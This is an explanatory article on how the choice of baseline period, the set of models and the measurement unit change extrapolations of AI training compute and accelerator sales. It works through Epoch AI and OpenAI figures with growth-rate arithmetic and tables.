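# Choosing the baseline period when extrapolating growth in AI compute and accelerator purchases

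## What a baseline period is and how much it changes a forecast

Most forecasts of AI computing power are extrapolations. A forecaster measures how fast some quantity has grown, such as the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, and assumes that it will keep growing at that rate from its current level. The baseline period is the span of past data the forecaster uses to estimate that rate. The forecaster has to judge when the period should start, and AI compute has grown so fast and so unevenly that moving the start by a year or two can change the forecast several-fold.

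Suppose two forecasters want to estimate how much computing power the chip industry will sell in the third quarter of 2029. Both use the sales database of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, and start from the third quarter of 2025, when Epoch AI's median estimates add up to the equivalent of about 3.9 million Nvidia H100 chips. The first forecaster fits a trend to every quarter since 2022, as Epoch AI did, and finds growth of 3.3x a year. Four years at that pace bring quarterly sales to about 460 million H100s. The second regards the jump in sales in 2023 as a one-off and uses the 2.5x a year that Epoch AI reports for the period from 2024 onward, which gives about 150 million.

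Both forecasters did the arithmetic correctly. Their forecasts for 2029 differ threefold because they disagree about whether to count 2022 and 2023. A third forecaster who applied the same method to 2023 alone, when sales grew roughly 6x, would predict sales of 5 billion H100s in a single quarter. Hardly anyone would believe that number, which is about 250 times what the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025.

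### The quantities in a compute forecast

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as additions or multiplications). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3, released in 2020, and 2.1 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, released in 2023. It estimates 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Forecasts of training compute often focus on frontier models, meaning those that were among the ten largest by training compute when they were released.

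Accelerators are chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs or Google's TPUs. One accelerator can be many times as powerful as another, so the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. Epoch AI converts chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's peak, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

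These figures come from specification sheets, and real performance can differ from them. The choice of unit also affects the growth rate. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), compared two measures of the world's AI chips. Capacity grew 2.6x in a year measured in 8-bit operations, but 4.6x on an index of how much agentic inference (running finished models on long, multi-step tasks) the chips could support. A forecaster has to choose the unit before choosing the baseline period.

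Chip totals can measure new capacity or installed capacity. New capacity is the computing power of the chips sold or delivered in a given quarter or year. Installed capacity is the computing power of all the chips accumulated up to a date. If new capacity grows by the same factor every year, installed capacity eventually grows by that factor too. When growth in new capacity changes, growth in installed capacity adjusts more slowly. For example, if an industry sells 1 unit in its first year, then 6, 15 and 37.5 in the next three, its sales growth drops from 6x to 2.5x in the third year and stays there. The accumulated total goes from 1 to 7, 22 and 59.5, so it grows by 7x, then 3.1x, then 2.7x, still falling towards 2.5x.

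A similar gap appears in the real figures. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that installed capacity tripled in 2025 while new capacity grew 2.7x. The two are easy to confuse. Epoch AI introduces its 3.3x figure as growth in "total available computing capacity", but it fitted that trend to quarterly sales, which are new capacity.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is what companies spend on assets that last for years. For AI, this means accelerators and the servers, networks and buildings around them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, spending on the chips had reached tens of billions of dollars a quarter, before networking and data-centre construction. Because capex is measured in dollars, converting a capex trend into a compute trend requires an assumption about how much computing power a dollar will buy.

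### Two choices behind the word "baseline"

"Baseline" can mean either the period used to estimate the growth rate or the level from which the projection starts. A forecaster can choose these separately, for example by estimating the rate from 2022–2025 data and starting the projection from the latest quarter or from an average of the last few quarters.

Both the starting count and the growth rate affect a forecast, as a newspaper projection from August 2026 shows. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, 2026) used Epoch AI's figure of about 20 million AI chips in the world's data centres and projected that the number would double roughly every nine months, reaching about 200 million by the end of 2028. The arithmetic works if the count starts in mid-2026, since thirty months contain three and a third doublings, or a tenfold increase.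 If the 20 million chips instead grew 3.3x a year, the total would be nearly 400 million by the end of 2028. With the original doubling time but a starting count of 16 million, it would be about 160 million.

The starting level can itself be quite uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the industry had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install. If the delay was one quarter, about 16 million H100e were running at that date; if it was two quarters, about 12 million. A forecast that starts a fifth too low stays a fifth too low in every later year, whereas an error in the growth rate compounds. The highest of those three levels is 1.7 times the lowest, and two forecasts starting from the same level, one growing 3.3x a year and the other 2.5x, would differ by that factor after about 22 months.

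A forecaster can also mistakenly apply a growth rate measured on new capacity to installed capacity. The result will look plausible, but the two series need not grow at the same rate. The forecaster has to catch the mismatch because nothing in the calculation prevents it.

### From past data to a projection

The projection itself is one line:

X(t) = X₀ × gᵗ

Here X₀ is the starting level, t is the number of years ahead, and g is the growth factor, the number by which the quantity is multiplied each year. The first forecaster's forecast is 3.9 million × 3.3⁴, or 3.9 million × 119.

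The baseline period affects the forecast through g. The crudest way to estimate g is to divide the last value in the period by the first and raise the result to the power of one over the number of years between them. In Epoch AI's table, sales were about 0.92 million H100e in the first quarter of 2024 and 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025. That is a factor of 4.2 in a year and a half, and 4.2 to the power of 1/1.5 is 2.6. So the table behind the 3.3x also gives a rate close to 2.5x if the baseline starts in 2024. This method uses only the first and last quarters, so an unusual value in either can distort the estimate.

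A log-linear fit uses all the points. The forecaster takes the logarithm of each value and plots it against time. A quantity that grows by a constant factor then lies on a straight line, so the task is to find the line that fits best:

log₁₀ X = a + b × t

The usual method, least squares, picks the a and b that make the sum of the squared vertical distances between points and line as small as possible. The growth factor is then 10 to the power of b. With y for the logarithm of X, and t̄ and ȳ for the averages over the period, the slope is:

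b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

The starting date matters so much because the term (tᵢ − t̄) weights each point's effect on the slope by its distance in time from the middle of the period. The oldest quarters therefore affect the slope as much as the newest, and dropping the first year removes some of the most influential points.

Published forecasts state growth in several ways. Besides the growth factor, the common ones are the doubling time and orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, where one OOM is a factor of ten. The conversions are:

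OOMs a year = log₁₀ g

doubling time in months = 12 × log₁₀ 2 / log₁₀ g

For the three rates in the opening example they give:

| Growth factor | OOMs a year | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x a year | 0.40 | 9.1 months | 2.5 years | 39-fold |
| 3.3x a year | 0.52 | 7.0 months | 1.9 years | 119-fold |
| 6x a year | 0.78 | 4.6 months | 1.3 years | 1,296-fold |

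The 2.5x a year therefore matches the growth rate in the title of *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Epoch AI's Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You (2026).

Doubling times are intuitive but harder to combine than growth factors, which multiply, or OOMs, which add. Epoch AI estimates that capex at the largest cloud companies grows about 70% a year, and that what a dollar buys in AI chips improves about 30% a year. If chips keep a constant share of the spending, computing power grows by 1.7 × 1.3, or about 2.2x a year. In OOMs, the same calculation is 0.23 + 0.11 = 0.34 a year. The corresponding doubling times are 16 and 32 months, and most people would need a calculator to work out that they combine to ten and a half months.

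### How differences in the growth factor compound

If two projections start from the same level, the starting level cancels and the ratio between them depends only on the growth factors and the number of years:

X₁(t) / X₂(t) = (g₁ / g₂)ᵗ

Forecasts that assume growth of 3.3x and 2.5x per year differ by 32% after one year, which is within the uncertainty of many of the underlying chip estimates. They differ by a factor of 1.7 after two years, 3.0 after four, and 9.2 after eight. Forecasts that assume 6x and 2.5x per year differ by a factor of 2.4 after one year and 33 after four.

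Even small differences in growth rate compound over time. Epoch AI's page on training compute since 2010 gives a growth rate of 4.4x a year in its opening sentence and 4.7x in its table of results. The difference would scarcely matter in a forecast of next year's level, but the higher rate produces a forecast 30% above the lower one over four years and nearly twice as high over ten.

The disagreement looks smaller when forecasting a date. Growth of a hundredfold takes 5.0 years at 2.5x a year and 3.9 years at 3.3x, so two people whose forecasts for four years' time differ threefold may differ by only 14 months about when the quantity will cross a given threshold. Whether the level or the date matters more depends on how the forecast will be used. Someone planning electricity supply for a particular year needs the level, and a factor of three is enormous for that purpose.

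A confidence interval for the growth rate does not include the uncertainty that comes from choosing a baseline period. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x around its 3.3x estimate, calculated from the standard error of the fitted slope. The calculation assumes that the growth rate was constant throughout the period and that quarterly figures scatter randomly around the trend, so the interval measures only how precisely the data determine that rate. It does not allow for a break, a date at which the rate itself changed, or for the possibility that the next four years will resemble only part of the past. It also omits uncertainty about the starting date, which the analyst fixed before running the regression. Compounded over four years, the interval runs from 53-fold to 283-fold growth, which excludes the 39-fold growth predicted by the forecaster who starts in 2024.

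## Choosing a period for the largest training runs

Early extrapolations of training compute are now old enough to check against what followed. *AI and Compute*, which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published at OpenAI in May 2018, estimated the training compute of 15 well-known systems that had used a lot of it for their time. Training compute rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind presented in 2017. Amodei and Hernandez put the doubling time at 3.4 months, or about 11.5x growth a year.

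OpenAI had reason to start the period in 2012, because researchers rarely trained AI systems on GPUs before then. When it later extended its data back to 1959, it found that compute had doubled only about every two years until 2012. Over three years, compute grows 2.8x at that rate and about 1,500x if it doubles every 3.4 months, OpenAI's estimate for the period starting in 2012.

OpenAI expected cost to limit growth eventually, but it thought the trend could last several more years and warned against being confident that it would stop soon. As late as 2022, Lohn and Musser projected training costs from the 3.4-month doubling time, according to Sevilla, Heim and colleagues in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). Lohn and Musser concluded that such growth was unsustainable and that a slowdown might already have begun.

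### What happened after 2018

In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's data and found that growth in the compute used for the largest training runs had slowed. It had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Lyzhov estimated that a run on OpenAI's trend line would have needed about 100 times the compute of GPT-3 and cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

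Lyzhov's figures also show how much the starting level matters. Nine missing doublings amount to a factor of about 500, so the 100-fold gap makes sense only if the largest run at the start of 2018 was several times above the trend line. A forecaster who started from AlphaGo Zero would have overestimated GPT-3's compute about 400-fold.

The apparent standstill depends on an estimate of AlphaGo Zero's training compute that has since changed. OpenAI's figures imply that the program took about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Epoch AI's current list of notable models gives 6.5 × 10²⁰, about 230 times less. If the lower figure is right, GNMT, a Google translation system from September 2016, held the record at the start of 2018, with 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. GPT-3 came 44 months after GNMT and used 47 times as much compute, so the record still grew by about 2.9x a year, which is slow for the field.

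OpenAI's trend fails as a forecast on either estimate. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months from GNMT onward, the largest training run of May 2020 would have used about 170 times as much compute as GPT-3.

With the lower estimate, the growth rate also depends on when the baseline period ends. From AlexNet to GNMT, compute doubled every 3.5 months, almost exactly OpenAI's rate. But no other model on this list broke GNMT's record before 2018. Measured to the end of 2017, the record doubled every 4.6 months, or grew 6.2x a year instead of 10.9x.

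### One trend that slowed, or two trends mixed together

Sevilla and colleagues tried to explain why their estimate of the growth rate was so much lower than OpenAI's. They had collected data on 123 milestone systems, about three times as many as earlier studies, and they split the data at AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. They also separated "large-scale" models, which used far more compute than others of their time, from "regular-scale" models. The table shows the doubling times they found, with growth factors in brackets.

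| Models | September 2012 to December 2017 | December 2017 to February 2022 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 months (9.5x a year) | 4.5 months (6.3x) | 5.7 months (4.3x) |
| Regular-scale | 4.5 months (6.3x) | 4.2 months (7.2x) | 5.7 months (4.3x) |
| Large-scale, from September 2015 | 3.0 months (16x) | 8.7 months (2.6x) | 10.7 months (2.2x) |

The text of the comparison gives the dividing date, AlphaZero's release, as December 2018, but the table of results uses December 2017. The table is correct, since DeepMind released the AlphaZero paper on 5 December 2017.

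With all models included, the doubling time for the whole period is longer than in either part because the fitted line drops between the periods. It ends the earlier period at about 10²¹ FLOP and starts the later one at about 5 × 10¹⁹, twenty times lower. All seven large-scale models in the earlier period came out in its last 27 months, so they pulled up the end of the line and made it steeper. A single line through all the data has to span the drop, so it is flatter than either of the separate lines. Splitting a period can therefore raise the measured growth rate in both parts, for a reason that a forecaster can't see from the growth rates alone.

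Sevilla and colleagues offered two readings of these results. A single trend may have slowed after 2017, or companies may have started a separate trend of very large models in late 2015 while ordinary models kept growing at much the same rate as before. On the second reading, OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time came from mixing the two groups. Its data began with ordinary models and ended with very large ones, so the fitted line included the jump between the groups as well as the growth within each.

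They preferred the explanation with two trends for two reasons. It fitted what happened after 2017 better than OpenAI's single trend, which Lyzhov had shown did not continue. They also thought that a sharp change in funding explained the very large models. Outside estimates put the cost of training AlphaGo Zero at $35 million, AlphaStar (which plays the video game StarCraft II) at $12 million and GPT-3 at $4.6 million. Sevilla and colleagues treated these costs as rough, and the AlphaGo Zero figure is presumably much too high if Epoch AI's newer compute estimate is correct.

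The statistics give some support to their preference. For all models together, the 95% intervals for the doubling time are 2.8 to 6.2 months before AlphaZero and 3.3 to 7.1 months after it. These overlap so much that a slowdown can barely be distinguished from no change. The intervals for large-scale models, 2.1 to 3.5 months and 5.4 to 14.6 months, do not overlap. However, the earlier interval comes from only seven models, including the AlphaGo programs, released in little more than two years.

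A weakness of the two-trend explanation is how Sevilla and colleagues chose the large-scale models. They picked them by eye from a chart, then looked for a rule that would reproduce the choice. The rule counts a model as large-scale if the logarithm of its compute is at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models published around the same time. The exact threshold matters little. Lowering it to 0.6 and then to 0.54 raised the doubling time for large-scale models from 2016 to 2022 from 10.3 months to 10.7 and then 11.6. But every version sorts models by compute, the same quantity whose growth is being measured, and Sevilla and colleagues said that they were not confident in the distinction.

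The two trends also could not have stayed separate for long. For 2016 to 2022, Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled every 5.9 months for regular-scale models and every 10.7 months for large-scale ones. At the start of 2022, the fitted line for large-scale models was about 30 times higher. At those growth rates, regular-scale models would have caught up in about five and a half years. So even a forecaster who accepted the explanation had reason not to extrapolate the large-scale trend far.

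In February 2022, a forecaster could have used this one comparison to get a growth factor anywhere from 2.2x to 7.2x a year. Over four years, the higher rate gives a result about 120 times as large as the lower one.

### How the choice of models changes the baseline

By 2024, Epoch AI had 333 compute estimates for notable models released since 2010, more than three times as many as in the 2022 study. It counts a model as notable if, for example, other researchers have cited it more than 1,000 times, it set a record on a recognised benchmark, or many people use it. By then it had also switched to the top-ten definition of frontier models.

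Its results depended on both the period and the group of models. All the periods below end in May 2024.

| Models | Start of period | Growth factor | 90% interval | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 | 4.1x a year | 3.7x to 4.6x | 280-fold |
| Frontier models | 2010 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x | 790-fold |
| Frontier models | about 2018 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x | 310-fold |
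| Notable language models | June 2017 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x | 8,100-fold |
| Top ten language models | about mid-2020 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x | 630-fold |

Moving the start from 2010 to 2018 lowers the growth rate for frontier models from 5.3x to 4.2x a year, which cuts a four-year forecast by a factor of 2.5. Keeping the 2010 start but switching from frontier models to all notable models lowers the growth rate to 4.1x a year and cuts the forecast by a factor of 2.8. The choice of models therefore matters about as much here as the starting date, although forecasters tend to state the date more prominently.

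To get the 4.2x figure, Epoch AI also left out two AlphaGo systems as outliers and placed the slowdown in 2018 because that date gave the best fit. The data would allow any date from late 2016 to mid-2019.

The definition of the frontier affects the growth estimate even when the period and the database stay the same. Epoch AI reports that its old definition, based on standard deviations, would have given growth of 3.7x a year from 2010 to May 2024, while the top-ten definition gave 5.3x. Extrapolated over four years, the two rates produce forecasts that differ by a factor of about four. The exact cut-off matters much less. Epoch AI tried every cut-off from the top five to the top twenty and found growth factors between 5.15x and 5.44x.

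The choice of models has such an effect partly because it can change which years the data cover. The large-scale group in the 2022 study had no models from before September 2015, so a baseline using that group could cover only about six and a half years. Epoch AI similarly began its trend for language models in June 2017 because it had only 21 compute estimates for notable language models from before then. That was the month Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all later language models.

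Models can also be spread unevenly within the period. Sevilla and colleagues had 20 models for 2010 to 2016 and 79 for 2016 to 2022, so four-fifths of the points in a fit to all of them come from the second half. If growth had changed midway, the fit would mostly have reflected the later years. Adding more recent models to a database shifts the balance further, even if the dates stay the same.

Sometimes the start date makes almost no difference. Sevilla and colleagues could not tell whether the deep-learning era had begun in 2010 or 2012, so they tried both and found doubling times of 5.6 and 5.7 months. Moving the start date matters a great deal only when it adds or removes years with a different growth rate.

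Epoch AI recommended 4x to 5x a year both as a summary of recent growth and as a baseline for forecasts, before adjusting for bottlenecks or accelerations. That range covers three of the five rows in its results. Frontier growth since 2010 falls slightly outside it, and the 9.5x for notable language models is far above it.

### Language models catching up

The language model growth rate of 9.5x a year would have been a poor choice, even though language models are the systems most forecasters care about. They grew so fast partly because they started well below the frontier and caught up with it. The table illustrates this with OpenAI's GPT series, comparing each model with the largest earlier run on Epoch AI's current list.

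| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with the largest earlier run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | about 1/480 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | about 1/5 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 2.8 times |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 7.8 times |

Training compute rose about 17,000-fold from GPT-1 to GPT-3, in two years. To see where the growth came from, write the compute of the models in question as

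L(t) = F(t) × s(t)

where F is the compute of the largest run in the whole field and s is the ratio of L to F. The growth of L is then the growth of F multiplied by the growth of s. Between June 2018 and May 2020 the largest run in the field grew 36-fold. The other factor of 480 came from s rising from 1/480 to 1, when GPT-3 itself became the largest run.

F can keep growing for as long as developers can build and pay for larger training runs, but s has to stop growing once the models reach the frontier, because the largest model defines the frontier. After GPT-3, OpenAI could increase its training compute only by raising the frontier. GPT-4 used 68 times as much compute as GPT-3 and came out 2.8 years later, so growth was about 4.5x a year, compared with about 130x a year from GPT-1 to GPT-3.

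Fitting one line to the whole series mixes these two kinds of growth. Epoch AI found growth of 10.9x a year across five flagship GPT models, with a 90% interval from 4.0x to 62.6x. It considered that estimate very noisy and thought a slowing trend would describe the models better.

The same pattern appears in the wider data. Epoch AI's 9.5x and 5.0x growth rates cover different models and start at different dates, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. But a single line that Epoch AI fitted to the top ten language models from June 2017 onward gave 10.0x a year. The lower rate therefore came from starting in mid-2020, which halved the estimate, and not from choosing only the largest models. Growth must have been roughly 25x a year in the first three years to average 10x over nearly seven years and 5x over the last four.

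The longer period is not necessarily safer here, despite containing more data, because the extra years include a rise that the models could make only once. Lengthening the period further would spread that rise over more years, which would reduce its effect on the annual rate but not eliminate it. A forecaster can check for this problem by comparing the chosen models' training compute with that of the largest runs in the field at the start and end of the period. If the models' compute has risen a lot relative to the largest runs, the measured growth includes catching up.

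The frontier as a whole may have gone through something similar before 2018. Epoch AI suggests that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the computing power already available, so researchers could scale them up quickly by using more of the existing chips, until runs above about 10²² FLOP required large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, but OpenAI's description of the early years fits it. From 2012 to 2014, most of the results in *AI and Compute* used one to eight GPUs, and from 2014 to 2016 the largest used 10 to 100. If the explanation is right, OpenAI measured its 3.4-month doubling time while the whole field was catching up with the available hardware.

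### Current growth rates

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Starting in 2020 leaves out most of the years in which language models were catching up. For this figure, Epoch AI counts the five largest language models instead of the ten largest models of any kind. The 90% interval is 4x to 6x, and over four years the upper end gives a forecast about five times as large as the lower end. The central figure has been steady. Epoch AI found 5.0x for 2020 to 2024, and its *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives 4.8x since 2020.

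This steadiness is weaker evidence about 2026 than it might appear, because the largest training run Epoch AI knows of is still Grok 4, from July 2025. At 5x a year, the largest run would have grown more than eightfold by November 2026. Developers may have trained such a model without publishing enough information for an estimate, or they may not have kept increasing training compute at that rate. A forecaster who writes "since 2020" beside the growth factor should therefore also give the date of the last data point.

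Growth since 2020 also looks slower for the largest run alone. Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3, or 4.2x growth a year, while the trend among the top five language models rose about 10,000-fold. GPT-3 was well ahead of the other language models of its time, so measuring from it gives a lower growth rate than measuring from the group. Over four years, growth of 5x a year gives a forecast twice as large as growth of 4.2x.

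The individual compute estimates are uncertain too. In 2018, OpenAI aimed to be correct within a factor of two or three, but many developers have since stopped publishing the details that made this possible. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its database, describes three classes of estimates, with 90% intervals of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. GPT-4 is in the least certain class because its estimate relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. Growth between GPT-3 and GPT-4 would have been 1.3x a year if GPT-4's true compute were at the low end of its interval, and 15x a year if it were at the high end.

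Fitting a line to many models reduces this problem if the errors are independent, because overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel, but it doesn't remove errors that many models share. When a developer publishes very little, Epoch AI may infer a model's training compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. If the new model uses compute more efficiently than the comparison models did, this method overestimates its training compute. Epoch AI tries to limit the error by comparing models of similar efficiency.

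Shared errors of this kind are most likely among the newest models, which have a large effect on the slope. Suppose the models are spread evenly over five years and every estimate from the last year is double the true value. The fitted growth factor is then about 14% too high, so true growth of 4.4x a year appears as 5x. If the forecaster uses only the last two and a half years, the same error makes the growth factor almost 50% too high.

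## Choosing a period for accelerator purchases

One advantage of chip sales data over training run data is that Epoch AI's database has a figure for every quarter, so nobody has to decide which models count as the frontier. But the series starts only in 2022, and a single year dominates it.

Epoch AI published two growth rates for new capacity in 2026. On 9 January, its *Data Insights* reported growth of 3.3x a year since 2022. On 29 October, Juniewicz and You reported 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023.

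### What happened in 2023

According to Epoch AI's median estimates, Nvidia sold about 77,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2022 and 450,000 in the last quarter of 2023, or 5.8 times as many. Most of the rise came between the first quarter of 2023, when it sold 92,000, and the third, when it sold 343,000. Epoch AI links the surge to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and to Nvidia's H100, which had just come onto the market.

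The timing in these figures is approximate because Nvidia's financial quarters end about a month after the calendar quarters. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database converts sales to calendar quarters by assuming a constant rate within each financial quarter, which smooths out sharp changes.

Better chips contributed more to the surge than higher sales numbers did. Nvidia sold about 770,000 AI chips in 2022 and 1.29 million in 2023, or 1.7 times as many. The average chip was also 2.4 times as powerful, because the H100, which is equivalent to 3.2 A100s, was replacing the A100. Together, these two factors increased the total computing power sold by a factor of 4.1.

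Revenue grew almost as fast as computing power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware and related services as $11.3 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023 and $38.9 billion in the next, 3.4 times as much. Customers therefore got somewhat more computing power per dollar, but most of the growth in computing power came from higher spending. Buyers reportedly faced a widespread shortage of H100s in 2023, so some of that year's demand may not have led to sales until 2024.

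The surge looks different depending on how the forecaster measures a year's growth. Comparing yearly totals gives a lower rate for 2023 and a higher one for 2024 than comparing fourth quarters does:

| Series and comparison | Growth in 2023 | Growth in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, yearly totals | 4.1x | 3.0x |
| Nvidia, fourth quarters | 5.8x | 2.8x |
| All makers in the database, yearly totals | 4.6x | 4.1x |
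| All makers in the database, fourth quarters | 5.9x | 3.6x |

Sales rose sharply during 2023, so the 2023 total includes months of lower sales, while the 2024 total covers a full year at the new level. A forecaster who has only yearly totals and drops 2023 growth from the baseline therefore still includes part of the surge in the growth from 2023 to 2024. Epoch AI's "roughly 6x" matches the comparison of fourth quarters.

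### Starting before or after the surge

The next table shows how the growth factor changes with the quarter in which the baseline period starts. The figures come from log-linear fits to Epoch AI's median estimates, and all the periods end in the third quarter of 2025.

| First quarter of the period | Nvidia only | All makers in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2022 | 3.3x a year | 3.9x a year |
| Q1 2023 | 3.2x | 3.8x |
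| Q3 2023 | 2.7x | 3.1x |
| Q1 2024 | 2.7x | 2.7x |

The Nvidia figures show the effect of the start date better, because the database covers Nvidia from the beginning. Dropping 2022 hardly changes the result, because two effects nearly cancel. Nvidia's sales rose only 8% between the second and fourth quarters of that year, and removing a slow year raises the estimate. But dropping 2022 also moves the surge from near the middle of the period to near the start, where it has less effect on the fitted slope because only a few low quarters come before it.

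Moving the start another six months, to the third quarter of 2023, lowers growth to 2.7x. Moving it later than that makes little difference. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether the baseline should include the spring and summer of 2023, but doesn't need to know exactly when the surge ended. Extrapolating four years ahead with those months included gives almost 120-fold growth in Nvidia's sales, compared with about 55-fold without them.

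One reason to exclude the surge is that ChatGPT's release was a single event, and another surge like it would need a second event of similar size. But growth may simply be uneven, in which case the average over a slow year and a very fast one is more informative than a quieter period chosen afterwards. Four years of data can't settle this, because they contain only one surge and so give almost no information about how often surges happen. How the forecaster treats the surge year then depends on whether sales stayed on a higher path (a level shift) or would have returned to the old one (a pulse).

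### Makers that enter the data late

Some of the measured growth in the figures for all makers comes from the database covering more companies over time. Epoch AI's estimates begin in 2022 for Nvidia, in 2023 for Google and in 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei. (The table of quarterly sales also has a partial entry for Google in late 2022.) When a company first appears, total recorded sales jump even if it had been selling chips for years.

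The biggest jump comes in the first quarter of 2024. Recorded sales rose 73% from the quarter before, but sales by Nvidia and Google, the two makers already in the database, rose only 30%.

When Epoch AI published the 3.3x figure, it noted that the later additions made up less than 10% of total chip production as of the first quarter of 2024 and concluded that they probably had little effect on the growth rate. The less-than-10% share is correct for all chips sold up to that date, of which the three companies account for about 9%. But Epoch AI fitted its trend to quarterly sales, and the three companies account for 25% of sales in that quarter.

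A fit starting in 2022 gives growth of 3.9x a year for all makers and 3.3x for Nvidia alone. Some of that gap could be real if the other companies had grown faster than Nvidia, but the available data don't suggest that they did. Between the first and last quarters of 2023, Nvidia's sales grew 4.9x and Google's 3.4x. From 2024, when the database covers all five companies, Nvidia and the total both grow 2.7x a year.

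A likely reason Epoch AI published 3.3x and not 3.9x is that it included the table's partial fourth quarter of 2025, in which Nvidia's figures stop on 26 October and AMD has no entry. Including that quarter lowers the fit for all makers from 3.9x to 3.4x. Epoch AI's description doesn't say whether it left the quarter out, and revisions may also have contributed, since it updated the table after publishing the analysis. If it did include the quarter, two errors in opposite directions nearly cancelled, and the result happens to match Nvidia's growth over complete quarters.

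A forecaster can easily avoid both errors. They can estimate growth from only the companies that the database covers throughout the period, then apply that rate to a starting level that includes all companies. Or they can start the period in 2024, when coverage is complete. Either way, the period should end with a full quarter.

Epoch AI's figures start in 2022 because older information was harder to find and because it mainly wanted to count the chips in use. Sales had grown so fast that the last two years of shipments made up most of that total. These are good reasons for a count of chips, but they have no bearing on whether 2022 belongs to the current trend. Readers may wrongly take "since 2022" as a judgement that it does.

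Epoch AI's figures on who owns the chips begin later, in the first quarter of 2024, probably because that is the first quarter with full coverage. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud data centres (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), held 63% of the world's AI computing power in that quarter and 71% in the fourth quarter of 2025. Calculating a share requires a complete total. If the series had started earlier, it would have left out the chips that Amazon designs and uses itself until 2024, and Amazon's share would have jumped when they were added, even if Amazon had bought nothing.

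### Growth since 2024

Starting in 2024 solves the coverage problem and leaves out the surge, but it makes the period short. For the seven quarters to the third quarter of 2025, the 90% interval for growth for all makers is 2.5x to 3.0x a year, calculated from the standard error of the slope. Epoch AI's later figure of about 2.5x, which covers more quarters, is at the bottom of that range.

Growth may have slowed further since 2024. Epoch AI reports some evidence of this but says the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recently started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its financial quarter in July 2026.

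The timing of new products can strongly affect a short baseline, as the previous change of chip generation shows. Nvidia began selling its Blackwell chips in late 2024, and Epoch AI counts each B200, the first main Blackwell model, as about 2.5 H100s. The table gives Nvidia's annualized growth before, during and after the changeover.

| Period | Nvidia's growth, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|
| Q4 2023 to Q3 2024 | 2.3x |
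| Q3 2024 to Q1 2025 | 4.2x |
| Q1 2025 to Q3 2025 | just under 2x |

A baseline that ends just after a new chip generation arrives will give a higher growth rate than one that ends just before. The usual remedy would be to start and end at the same stage of the product cycle. In the fourth quarter of 2022, H100s made up 42% of the computing power Nvidia sold, and two years later Blackwell chips made up 41%. Between those quarters, Nvidia's sales grew 4.0x a year. However, this is the only complete cycle in the data, and it contains the whole 2023 surge. A forecaster can remove the effect of the product cycle or the surge, but the data cover too short a period to remove both.

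Newer figures for Google's supplier are evidence against a slowdown. In a November 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Venkat Somala and Josh You estimate that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled its shipments of TPU computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e. The number of chips rose only about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful chips. An extra million H100e in one quarter is large compared with the 3.9 million that the whole industry sold a year earlier. However, the estimate covers one quarter at one company, which was partway through its own switch to a new chip generation.

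The quarterly estimates also have weaknesses that matter more over a short period. Epoch AI's table has identical figures for Amazon in every quarter of 2024 and higher ones from the start of 2025, and Huawei's follow the same pattern. Epoch AI sometimes estimates sales for a year or half-year and spreads them evenly across the quarters, so changes appear only when one of these longer periods ends and the next begins. The Amazon and Huawei increases account for 30% of the recorded rise in industry sales between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025.

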